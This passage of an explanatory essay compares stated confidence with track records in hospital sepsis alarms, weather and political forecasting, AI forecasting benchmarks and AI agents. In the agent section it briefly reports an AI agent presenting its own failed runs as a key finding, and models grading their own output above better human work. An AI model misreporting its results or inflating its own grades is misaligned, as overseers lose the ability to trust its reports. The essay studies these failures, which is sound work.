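A hospital's ability to detect drift depends on how many alarms it has. Wong and colleagues' figures imply that Emory's six hospitals would have had about 4,500 alarms in two months, counting each patient once. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the positive predictive value from 25% to 20%, a hospital needs about 1,100 alarms before the fall and 1,100 after it. The six hospitals together would collect 1,100 alarms in about two weeks, while the average hospital among them would take three months. Pooling their records would therefore reveal a problem that affects all of them, such as a faulty software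 update, sooner, but could hide one that affects a single hospital.

*Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) proposes that hospitals and vendors agree in advance on what counts as a failure. Vendors would explicitly promise, for example, that a model's probabilities match outcomes overall and for particular groups of patients. A statistically significant rise in calibration error above the level measured at deployment might count as a failure, which would lead to corrective action or suspension. Kelly concedes that many of these measures have no accepted limits. Statistical significance is also a poor limit by itself, because a large hospital network will detect changes too small to matter, while a small hospital may miss serious ones.

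### When local figures add most

A hospital with no record of its own can look at the published average. Lee, Won and colleagues combined 34 studies of sepsis models in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (2026) and found an average AUROC of 0.913 (95% confidence interval 0.887 to 0.933). But they calculated that a comparable model in a new setting could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.660 to 0.983. This range is wide because results differed so much between studies, even though the large number of studies made the confidence interval for the average narrow.

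A new hospital should use the second interval, which runs from weak to nearly perfect performance. When sites differ this much, an estimate that combines local and outside data should give the outside average little weight, so even a modest local record is valuable. The range overstates the variation for any single product, because the 34 studies tested different models with different definitions and time limits. But the studies may also miss some problems that arise in use, because several reused the same public datasets and most were retrospective.

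A single product's performance can vary much less between hospitals in the same health system. With the Sepsis-3 definition, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.88 at Mass General Brigham's academic hospitals, 0.90 at its community hospitals and 0.89 at its two small rural ones. These hospitals would have learned almost nothing new from measuring AUROC locally. Their positive predictive values probably still differed, because sepsis was more than four times as common at the academic hospitals as at the rural ones. A hospital that knows its own rate of sepsis can estimate much of that difference without waiting to count errors.

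The differences between departments were larger. Using an eight-hour limit, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. This gap of 0.14 is wider than the 0.10 between the best and worst of Wong and colleagues' four health systems, although the two groups counted differently. Nearly all patients in intensive care are very ill, which makes it harder to tell who is developing sepsis. A doctor in intensive care would therefore learn more from the tool's record in that unit than from its record across the whole hospital.

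*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports a related pattern within one hospital. In the emergency department, 95% of the clinical measurements had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 38% in intensive care. These percentages partly reflect the number of patients, because a department with more patients will show more statistically significant associations. The study's machine learning models performed more consistently across departments than simple scores with fixed rules.

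Age can matter as much as the department. In the per-patient analysis at Tufts, the AUROC was 0.86 for patients aged 34 to 69 and 0.75 for those over 69. Sepsis was more common among the older patients, which should have raised the positive predictive value, but that value was slightly lower for them (13.7% versus 15.6%). The model raised an alarm for nearly a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis. A hospital with many elderly patients could use these figures to anticipate poorer performance before it had its own record of the model's errors.

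Local figures therefore add most when a tool is new to a type of hospital, when its inputs depend on how staff work, or when the hospital wants to know how many alarms will be correct. They add less when the tool has already performed consistently in similar departments and the hospital knows how common the condition is among its patients. A hospital still needs local outcomes to choose a threshold, because the score that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 even after local retraining.

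### What clinicians see and ask for

Clinical tools seldom display their track record at the hospital using them. Of 130 tools described in journals by March 2024, 68 expressed uncertainty as a bare probability such as 70%, which was the most common method. Such a number can be ambiguous. For example, a sleep apnoea tool called BASH-GN can show a result of 30.9% without making clear whether this is the share of similar patients who have the condition or the share of nights on which this patient has it. A track record would remove some of this ambiguity, because whoever reported it would have to say what they counted.

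*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) reports interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know which patients a model was trained on, how many there were and who was left out. They used this to judge whether the model suited their patient, particularly if nobody had validated it locally. One said they could extrapolate from a clearly Dutch population to their own setting, but still wanted to see the patients' characteristics.

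That request is in effect a choice of reference class. Clinicians were trying to infer from the training data how the model would perform on their own patients. A local record of its performance could show this more directly. The inference is also risky, since the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 13% to 26% across the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study, even though all four had trained version 2 on their own patients.

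The clinicians also found AUROC hard to use. One explained that a model with an AUROC of 0.88 could still be bad if its balance between sensitivity and specificity didn't suit the question. Participants suggested instead reporting false positives and false negatives at thresholds that matter for treatment. The AI experts wanted the display to include a range of uncertainty so clinicians could recognise cases the model was not equipped to handle.

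The experts and clinicians disagreed about warnings. Some experts wanted the software to refuse predictions for patients outside the model's intended population, or to show a pop-up warning. Some clinicians preferred to judge for themselves whether the model suited a patient, and others expected colleagues to ignore another pop-up. Participants generally favoured a short summary inside the software they already used, with more detail available on request. The clinicians all worked in specialist hospitals, and people who volunteer for such interviews may be more interested in AI than their colleagues.

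A sepsis alarm could use that design by displaying that 20 of the last 100 alarms in this department were followed by sepsis within 12 hours, with a link to the definition, threshold and dates. The interviews show that clinicians want this information, but they don't show whether having it would help clinicians treat patients better.

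## What forecasters' track records show

Weather services and forecasting tournaments record a stated probability for every case and the outcome of nearly all of them, while hospitals mostly lack such records. The forecasting data show when people's stated probabilities need correcting and how well a forecaster's past accuracy predicts their later results.

### Weather forecasters and political experts

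The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. Its forecasters state the chance of rain for each twelve-hour period, a rain gauge soon shows whether it rained, and the next shift makes another forecast. People can become well calibrated under these conditions. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, collected 771 sets of forecasts from 14 forecasters in St. Louis and judged their probabilities for particular places "quite reliable and accurate". Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, drew a similar conclusion from several American programmes.

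The St. Louis forecasters were well calibrated on their usual question, the chance of rain at a given point, but not on a closely related one. When Winkler and Murphy asked for the chance of rain somewhere in the metropolitan area, their answers were considerably too low on average.

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) covers 169,163 forecasts for 42 American locations. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% passed its calibration test, which had enough cases to detect errors of about 4 to 8 percentage points. Low probabilities were much less accurate. The Weather Channel gave a same-day chance of 20% on 4,930 occasions, and it rained on only 5.5% of them. The software may be partly responsible, because forecasters chose a description such as "isolated thunder" and a program then set the probability. Fast feedback can't correct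 an error like this unless somebody compares the forecasts with the outcomes and changes the procedure.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts' political forecasts for twenty years, and many of those forecasts took years to resolve. According to Tetlock and Gardner, in *Superforecasting*, the average expert did only slightly better than random guesswork. Nate Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise* reports that, in the same study, about 15% of the events that experts called impossible happened, and about 25% of the events they called certain did not. Experts whom governments and the media consulted more often tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33, as Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recount in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*.

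Politics is also harder to model than the weather, so slow feedback is not the only possible explanation. But some people are well calibrated on political questions too. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers, won a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Its volunteers forecast political events up to about a year ahead and received regular scores. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the project's best forecasters gave probabilities that differed from the observed frequencies by an average of one percentage point. The project had selected these people for their accuracy, so the figure doesn't show that feedback would make everyone this well calibrated.

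### How well past accuracy predicts future accuracy

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years. After each season, which lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions, the project invited the most accurate 2% of forecasters to become "superforecasters". AI Impacts reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' performance in one year and the next, and says that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status.

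When the correlation between years is below 1, top forecasters tend to regress toward the mean, because some of them were lucky. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the top 2% is 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean. With a correlation of 0.65, that person's expected advantage the next year is 0.65 × 2.4, or about 1.6 standard deviations, which is still better than 94% of forecasters. But only about a quarter of the group would stay in the top 2%, far fewer than the 70% who kept their status. One likely reason is that the project put superforecasters on teams together, which improved their working conditions and offset some of the expected decline.

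Other comparisons give different correlations:

| Comparison | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two random halves of each person's questions | 0.74 | Atanasov and Himmelstein |
| Rank by Brier score, one season and the next | 0.37 and 0.44 | Atanasov and Himmelstein |
| Rank by prediction market earnings, one season and the next | 0.25 and 0.18 | Atanasov and Himmelstein |
| First 94 questions of a later tournament and the next 94 | 0.36 to 0.40 | Himmelstein and colleagues |

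The last row comes from *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021). Its forecasters answered only 14 of the 188 questions on average, so luck had more influence on each person's score.

The first row allows a rough estimate of how many questions it takes to separate skill from luck. Each half contained about 21 questions per person. A standard formula from the theory of testing (Spearman–Brown) then implies that two sets of n questions would have a correlation of about

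n / (n + 7.5).

That is 0.57 for 10 questions, 0.87 for 50 and 0.93 for 100, so a record of 100 questions is enough to rank a mixed group of volunteers fairly reliably within one period. The correlations between seasons are much lower than 0.93, even though each season had more than 100 questions. Some forecasters answered only a fraction of them, but forecasters also lose interest, work harder or face different questions from one season to the next. A longer record reduces the effect of luck but doesn't prevent these changes.

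Telling two good forecasters apart takes many more questions. Suppose one has a true average Brier score of 0.08 and the other 0.10, and the gap between them varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. Each would have to answer about 440 questions to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, reports that its 50-round test has only marginal statistical power.

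Atanasov and Himmelstein also compared a record with other information about a forecaster. They measured how strongly each item was related to accuracy on questions that had not gone into measuring it, for up to 515 people:

| Information about the forecaster | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecasts | 0.60 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 |
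| Calibration | 0.36 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Self-ratings of expertise were useless here as a guide to who forecast well, although people who rated themselves highly on one half of the questions also did so on the other half (a correlation of 0.97). This is a reason to ignore a forecaster's general assurances when a record is available, but it doesn't count against stated probabilities, because a general claim to expertise is different from a probability for a particular event. Calibration was also a weaker guide than discrimination, because most of these forecasters were fairly well calibrated and the best ones stood out mainly for their discrimination.

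A good record on one kind of question may give no advantage on another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with specialists in fields such as AI and climate change. On 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate. The superforecasters' records therefore gave them no clear lead, though a modest difference could easily go undetected with so few questions.

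### The outside view

In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team writing a textbook on decision making for Israeli schools. Its members estimated that they would finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked a colleague how similar teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the textbook.

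The team had estimated from the details of their own plan, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky called taking the inside view. Taking the outside view means ignoring most of those details and looking at how long similar projects took. This replaces the planner's own estimate, which resembles a model's stated confidence, with a track record.

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned this idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting:

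1. Choose a class of similar projects that are already complete.
2. Find out by what percentage each one exceeded its estimated cost.
3. Raise the new estimate by enough to cover the overruns in a chosen share of those projects.

Flyvbjerg prepared guidance on cost overruns for the British Department for Transport in 2004, and reviewers applied it to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The planners had estimated a cost of £255 million and raised it to £320 million to allow for surprises. In the guidance, half of past rail projects had overruns of 40% or less, and 80% had overruns of 57% or less. Based on the original £255 million estimate, the project therefore needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance.

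Some evidence suggests that correcting estimates against the record of similar past cases makes them more accurate. In a 2016 study of real projects, Batselier and Vanhoucke found that this method, called reference class forecasting, predicted both cost and duration more accurately than the usual methods. AI Impacts describes further evidence from the Good Judgment Project, whose trained forecasters recorded which techniques they used for each answer. Answers that used comparison classes had an average Brier score of 0.17 (lower is better), while the next-best technique averaged 0.26. But the forecasters chose their own techniques, and questions with an obvious comparison class may be easier.

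The main objection is that planners can choose the class to suit the answer they want. Trams run along streets, so the Edinburgh planners could have argued that their project belonged with roads, for which the guidance gave a typical overrun of 15%. The budget with an even chance of being enough would then have been £293 million, less than the planners' own figure. They could also have measured overruns from the signing of the construction contract instead of from the first public budget. Much of the increase has often happened by the time the contract is signed.

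This is another case of the reference class problem, and here money depends on which class is chosen. The British guidance limited the planners' choice by specifying in advance that trams count as rail. A hospital could do the same by defining "cases of this kind" before anyone sees the error rates.

Tetlock advises starting from the outside view and then adjusting cautiously for what is special about the case. The adjustment can account for information that the reference class leaves out, such as a contractor's bankruptcy. It also brings back some of the planner's judgment, so the adjusted estimates need their own track record to show whether the adjustments help.

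### Why raw scores mislead

A forecaster's average score depends on the questions as well as on skill. Suppose that two forecasters answered different questions:

| | Forecaster's Brier score | Crowd's score on the same questions | Compared with the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.08 | 0.07 | 14% worse |
| Forecaster B | 0.18 | 0.21 | 14% better |

Forecaster A has the lower (better) raw score because A's questions were easy. Forecaster B did better than the crowd on hard questions, so B is the better forecaster if both have answered enough questions and faced crowds of similar ability. Ranking by raw score would put them in the wrong order and reward anyone who deliberately picked easy questions.

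The Good Judgment researchers adjusted for question difficulty in two ways. In one, they took each forecaster's score on a question, subtracted the average score of everyone who answered it, and divided by the standard deviation of those scores. In the other, used for the public rankings, they gave anyone who skipped a question the median score for it, so forecasters gained no advantage by avoiding hard questions. More complex models, borrowed from educational testing, also estimate how well each question separates good forecasters from poor ones.

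Timing matters too, because most questions get easier as the deadline approaches. Someone who forecasts an election the night before will usually beat someone who did so three months earlier. Himmelstein and colleagues found that forecasters' results on the simplest score had a correlation of 0.36 between the two halves of the tournament. The correlation was 0.40 for a score that adjusted for timing and 0.36 for the model from educational testing, which also adjusted for timing. Accounting for difficulty is essential when people answer different questions, but the more complicated methods added little here.

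Forecasting scores can mislead when they are on different scales. The Good Judgment Project added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so a yes-or-no forecast of 50% scored 0.5 instead of the usual 0.25. AI Impacts gives the best superforecaster's score for the second year as 0.14, which for yes-or-no questions would be 0.07 on the usual scale.

The same problem arises when comparing AI systems at different sites. A system that is wrong in 9% of cases at a specialist hospital may be better than one that is wrong in 5% at a small clinic. If doctors reading the same images were wrong in 12% of cases at the hospital and 4% at the clinic, only the hospital's system makes fewer errors than the doctors.

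### Language models on live questions

*ForecastBench* (2024) is a continually updated test of AI forecasting that uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Some come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and the rest from data series such as share prices. In its first results, the leading models were less accurate than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's later report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave Brier scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

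AI systems likely matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms.

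The human data in this comparison dates from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing AI systems that keep improving with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026.

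A second objection is that forecasters receive the current market price for questions from prediction platforms. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench would have scored better by copying that price. None reliably beat it after correction for the number of forecasters tested. The correction is necessary because, at the usual 5% level, 527 tests would produce about 26 false successes if every forecaster were exactly as good as the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A good score on these questions therefore shows that a system can use the market price without making it worse, but gives little evidence of whether the system adds anything.

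Metaculus runs a separate contest in which teams of people and bots answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in summer 2026. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots.

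In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that by November 2026 AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on traditional questions. This strong record covers a particular type of question, and Alexander identifies the next problem as finding out how the success declines on other kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

The July announcement ranks systems by accuracy but gives no calibration figures, so an overseer can't use it to judge whether events that an AI forecaster gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time.

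### Leaked answers in tests on past questions

Testing a model on past questions is much quicker than waiting for new ones to resolve, but it works only if the model has no access to the outcomes. If its training data included later news, it may reproduce the result instead of forecasting it. A model that searches the web can also find the answer by accident, for example in an old article updated after the event. Search results may only imply the outcome, since a page on a politician's early career is more likely to exist if that politician later won.

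A few leaked answers can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose a model has a true Brier score of 0.101, as GPT-4.5 did on live questions, but the answers to a fifth of the questions in a test of past events have leaked to it. Its score on those questions is close to zero. If they are of average difficulty, its overall score falls to 0.8 × 0.101, or 0.081, which matches the superforecasters' score even though the model is no better at forecasting.

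*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that an AI system was indistinguishable from superforecasters on benchmarks that include 498 questions from an earlier study. How strong such a result is depends on how completely the researchers excluded information from after the forecast date. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that many such papers report leaks in their own procedures, and does not accept their claims of parity as conclusive. Results from live questions in 2026 are more convincing because they avoid this problem, but they take longer to get. For example, a system has to wait 50 days to appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard.

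Hospitals can apply the same principle by running a silent trial on new patients, whose images and reports the model can't have seen in training. A vendor's test on old X-rays may include some that it saw.

### Combining a probability with a record

Forecasting platforms don't have to choose between a stated probability and a track record. The Good Judgment Project collected a probability from each person for each question, then gave more weight to people with better records and to those who updated their forecasts more often. Suppose that one forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and another, whose record earns three times the weight, gives it 80%. The weighted average is

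(1 × 60% + 3 × 80%) / 4 = 75%.

The project then moved the average closer to 0 or 100%, a step known as extremizing. When several people have different pieces of evidence for the same conclusion, together they have more reason for confidence than any of them has alone, and averaging misses this. A common formula replaces the average p with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

With a = 1.5, a value that Atanasov and Himmelstein use, 75% becomes 84%.

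According to AI Impacts, the project's forecasts were more than 60% better than a simple average of ordinary forecasters, and 25% to 30% better than a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. It is less clear how much each step contributed. Much of the benefit may have come from identifying good forecasters, because individual superforecasters did almost as well as the combined forecast. An expert whom AI Impacts interviewed thought that extremizing had succeeded by luck, since it should usually bring small gains and occasionally large losses.

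Selection also seems to matter for AI forecasters. In Wilson's results, a team of the ten top bots almost tied with the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. This supports choosing bots by their record if the ten were picked for their results on other questions. If they were picked for their results on the questions used in the comparison, some of them were just lucky.

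Weighting forecasters only by their own accuracy can count the same information several times. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the example of 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom make identical forecasts while the other makes a very different one. That forecaster may have evidence the others lack, but an average would give the differing forecast little weight. A contribution score addresses this by measuring how much the crowd's accuracy changes when one person's forecasts are left out. Bots that run on the same language model could need a similar check, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

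A hospital with only one AI system has no other forecasters to weight it against, but it can still use the system's past record to adjust the confidence it states. Similarly, a viewer who knew The Weather Channel's record could have read a same-day forecast of a 20% chance of rain as about 5%.

New forecasters have no track record. Himmelstein and colleagues found that intelligence tests and similar measures helped predict accuracy at first, and that past performance became the better predictor as results accumulated. How closely a forecaster agrees with the crowd can also help predict accuracy before any outcomes are known. In the Good Judgment data, this agreement had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy. The measure works only when the crowd is usually right, and it penalises a forecaster who correctly disagrees.

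## Track records for general-purpose AI agents

When a system does one job, such as raising sepsis alarms or forecasting rain, its past results are easy to match to the next case. An AI agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, might repair a program and then draft a budget. Overseers can still keep a track record for an agent, but each entry needs more information, and the record goes out of date much sooner.

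### What the log needs

Suppose the fictional hospital also uses an agent for programming and office work. One entry in its log might look like this:

| Field | Fictional entry |
|---|---|
| Unit of work | Update the program that books the X-ray machines |
| Judge of success | Automatic tests, then a programmer who had not worked on the task |
| Severity of errors | One error: double bookings on public holidays, found before use |
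| Version | Model, instructions and tools as of 3 November |
| Human help | Two corrections, 25 minutes in total |

An agent's error rate can be much higher per task than per step. If an agent takes 40 steps, gets each one right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it completes only 67% of its tasks (0.99⁴⁰). Real agents recover from some mistakes, but an overseer who has to accept or reject finished work still needs the error rate for whole tasks.

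The user who asked for the work is often a poor judge of it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with a coding agent on tasks that included silent defects, which are errors that give no obvious sign. In 34 of 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), people rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A log that counts accepted work as successful would record most of those tasks as successes. People spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect, so checking time is worth recording too.

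A track record needs a separate field for severity because failures differ so much. When Scale AI analysed agents' failed attempts at freelance projects, 46% of the submissions had work below a professional standard, and 36% included incomplete or malformed files, such as truncated videos. A client notices an empty folder at once, but a wrong conclusion is easier to miss and can do more harm. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Even a careful log of a few hundred tasks can't rule out rare, severe failures.

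The version field has to cover both the model and its scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. Changing either one can change the error rate.

Human help matters because success with help doesn't show that an agent would succeed alone. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026), Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure measures how often people took part. It isn't an error rate, because people may have steered some changes that the AI would have got right alone, and the other 12% may include changes that failed later. The figure also depends on which tasks people give agents, so it could stay at 88% if agents improve and staff give them harder work.

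### A test made from one organisation's own work

A site can also test agents before relying on them, as the research organisation Epoch AI does with its own work. Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes choosing tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the test to measure progress. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results against a list of requirements that it would apply to an employee.

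The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues add that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The leaders' failure rate was 35% by requirement and 100% by task.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six newer models also fell short of the staff standard on every task in November, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two models are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, so an employer who looked only at the index would have expected similar results.

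Models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports general index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. A different model can also rank first on another broad test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though that model was weak at software engineering.

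These reversals are a good reason to test agents on local work. Epoch's results are a poor guide for a hospital. The October round also had only 11 tasks, so one or two unusual ones could shift an average by several points. Grading is expensive because people have to do it. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so a site that let models grade themselves could get an inflated record.

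### How well agents predict their own success

A site without a log could ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changes to several files. One copy of a model did the task and another copy estimated the chance of success. The second copy made its estimate before the work began, during the work, or after seeing the finished code. In a further version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving a figure. The last two rows of the table compare the best Brier score from these estimates with the score of a flat track record:

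| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction before the task | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average prediction after the task | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average prediction after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the task | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the task | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
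| Best Brier score of the three | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score of a flat track record | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

For all three models, the model's overall success rate predicts outcomes on these tasks better than its stated confidence does, although stated confidence is usually the better predictor on short questions. An overseer who knew only that GPT-5.2-Codex completes about a third of such tasks would have made better predictions than the model did.

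Seeing the finished code did not improve the models' predictions of whether it would work. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code raises a model's confidence and leads it to give less weight to the task's difficulty. In one case the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the task and 82% after it, but the code failed. The differences in AUROC could be due to chance, though, since the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex before the task runs from 0.50 to 0.75. Claude's estimates fell during the work on 97% of its tasks, but by similar amounts whether the task succeeded or failed.

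As with short questions, recalibration corrects only overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 42 points to 1. But the model's confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating successes from failures (AUROC 0.58), so most of the corrected predictions must be close to the overall success rate of 35%.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave ten models 499 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked them to predict after every tool call whether they would succeed. All ten were overconfident. Only four models' final predictions distinguished successes from failures significantly better than their predictions after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

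An agent's confidence may reflect how hard the task is more than how well a particular attempt is going. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested small agents on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Across different tasks, stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.74 in two sets of results. Among repeated attempts at the same task, its AUROC was 0.65 in both sets, while counting the steps so far gave 0.75 and 0.68.

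A step count is hard to interpret on its own. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that all 19 coding agents it studied took more steps on harder tasks. Comparing one agent's attempts across tasks suggested that long attempts fail more, but comparing different agents on the same task suggested that they fail less. The hospital should therefore compare an attempt's step count with those of the same agent's earlier attempts at similar tasks.

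### Whether past results improve the predictions

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from their own results. They offered each model nine programming tasks in a row, paying a dollar for each success and charging a dollar for each failure. The model could decline a task, and it saw the outcomes of those it accepted. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them.

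With experience, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 accepted fewer offers and earned much more, but GPT-4.1 hardly changed. After eight offers, all the models still predicted success more than half the time, and AUROC had improved only a little for most of them. The models that earned more did so mainly by declining more work, and they became little better at choosing which work to decline. Four successes in eight are compatible with any success rate from 16% to 84%, so eight outcomes gave a model no strong reason to lower its estimate all the way to 50%.

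The record may be more useful to somebody else. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own measured behaviour in nine evaluations, covering capability as well as tendencies such as giving in to a user's objections. They measured how closely the predictions tracked the actual rates:

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation, all evaluations | Correlation, capability only |
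|---|---|---|
| Model's view of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Model's view of itself, with its past results | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| A separate model's view, with the same past results | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Average measured results of other models | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Past results helped predict a model's behaviour, but a separate model made better use of them than the model itself did. The best predictor of a model's capability on a subject was how other models had done on it, because models largely do badly on the same subjects. Training a model on its own record improved some of its predictions about itself, but also changed the behaviour it was predicting.

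Another reason not to give the record to the agent doing the work is that seeing past failures may make it perform worse. In *The Cost of Failure* (2026), researchers inserted one to three failed actions, with their error messages, into an agent's history in ALFWorld. Its success rate fell by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with matched attempts, although the game situation was the same. A hospital could avoid this drop by sending its log to a separate predictor.

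Such a predictor can improve as the log grows, even without retraining. In *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026), a predictor based on the open model Qwen3.5-27B was right 75% of the time with 32 past records and 85% with 8,192. But only some of the tests involved agents, and few sites will have thousands of graded tasks for one version of an agent.

### Predicting success from the task

Because models find similar tasks hard, features of the task can stand in for missing experience. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted a method from school testing, in which every agent has an ability θ and every task a difficulty β. The chance of success is

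1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. They first estimated difficulty from the results of many agents, then trained a model to predict it from the task itself, using ratings by a language model and a numerical summary of the text.

On new tasks from SWE-bench Pro, these predictions had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for assigning each agent its average success rate. On SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 0.84 and 0.72. Average success rates give an AUROC above 0.5 here because Ge and colleagues pooled many agents, some much better than others. Because of this pooling, the 0.76 isn't directly comparable with the AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64 for single agents predicting their own success on SWE-bench Pro.

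The full predictions also relied on information an overseer lacks in advance, such as the correct solution. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) likewise found that a task's features can predict success, but it also used the solution. When Ge and colleagues used only ratings of the problem statement, the AUROC was 0.72 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.79 on SWE-bench Verified, so more than half of the gain over the flat rates remained.

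An even simpler feature is the time that a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Ge and colleagues cite *BRIDGE* (2026) for the finding that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Put into the formula above, this gives

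chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

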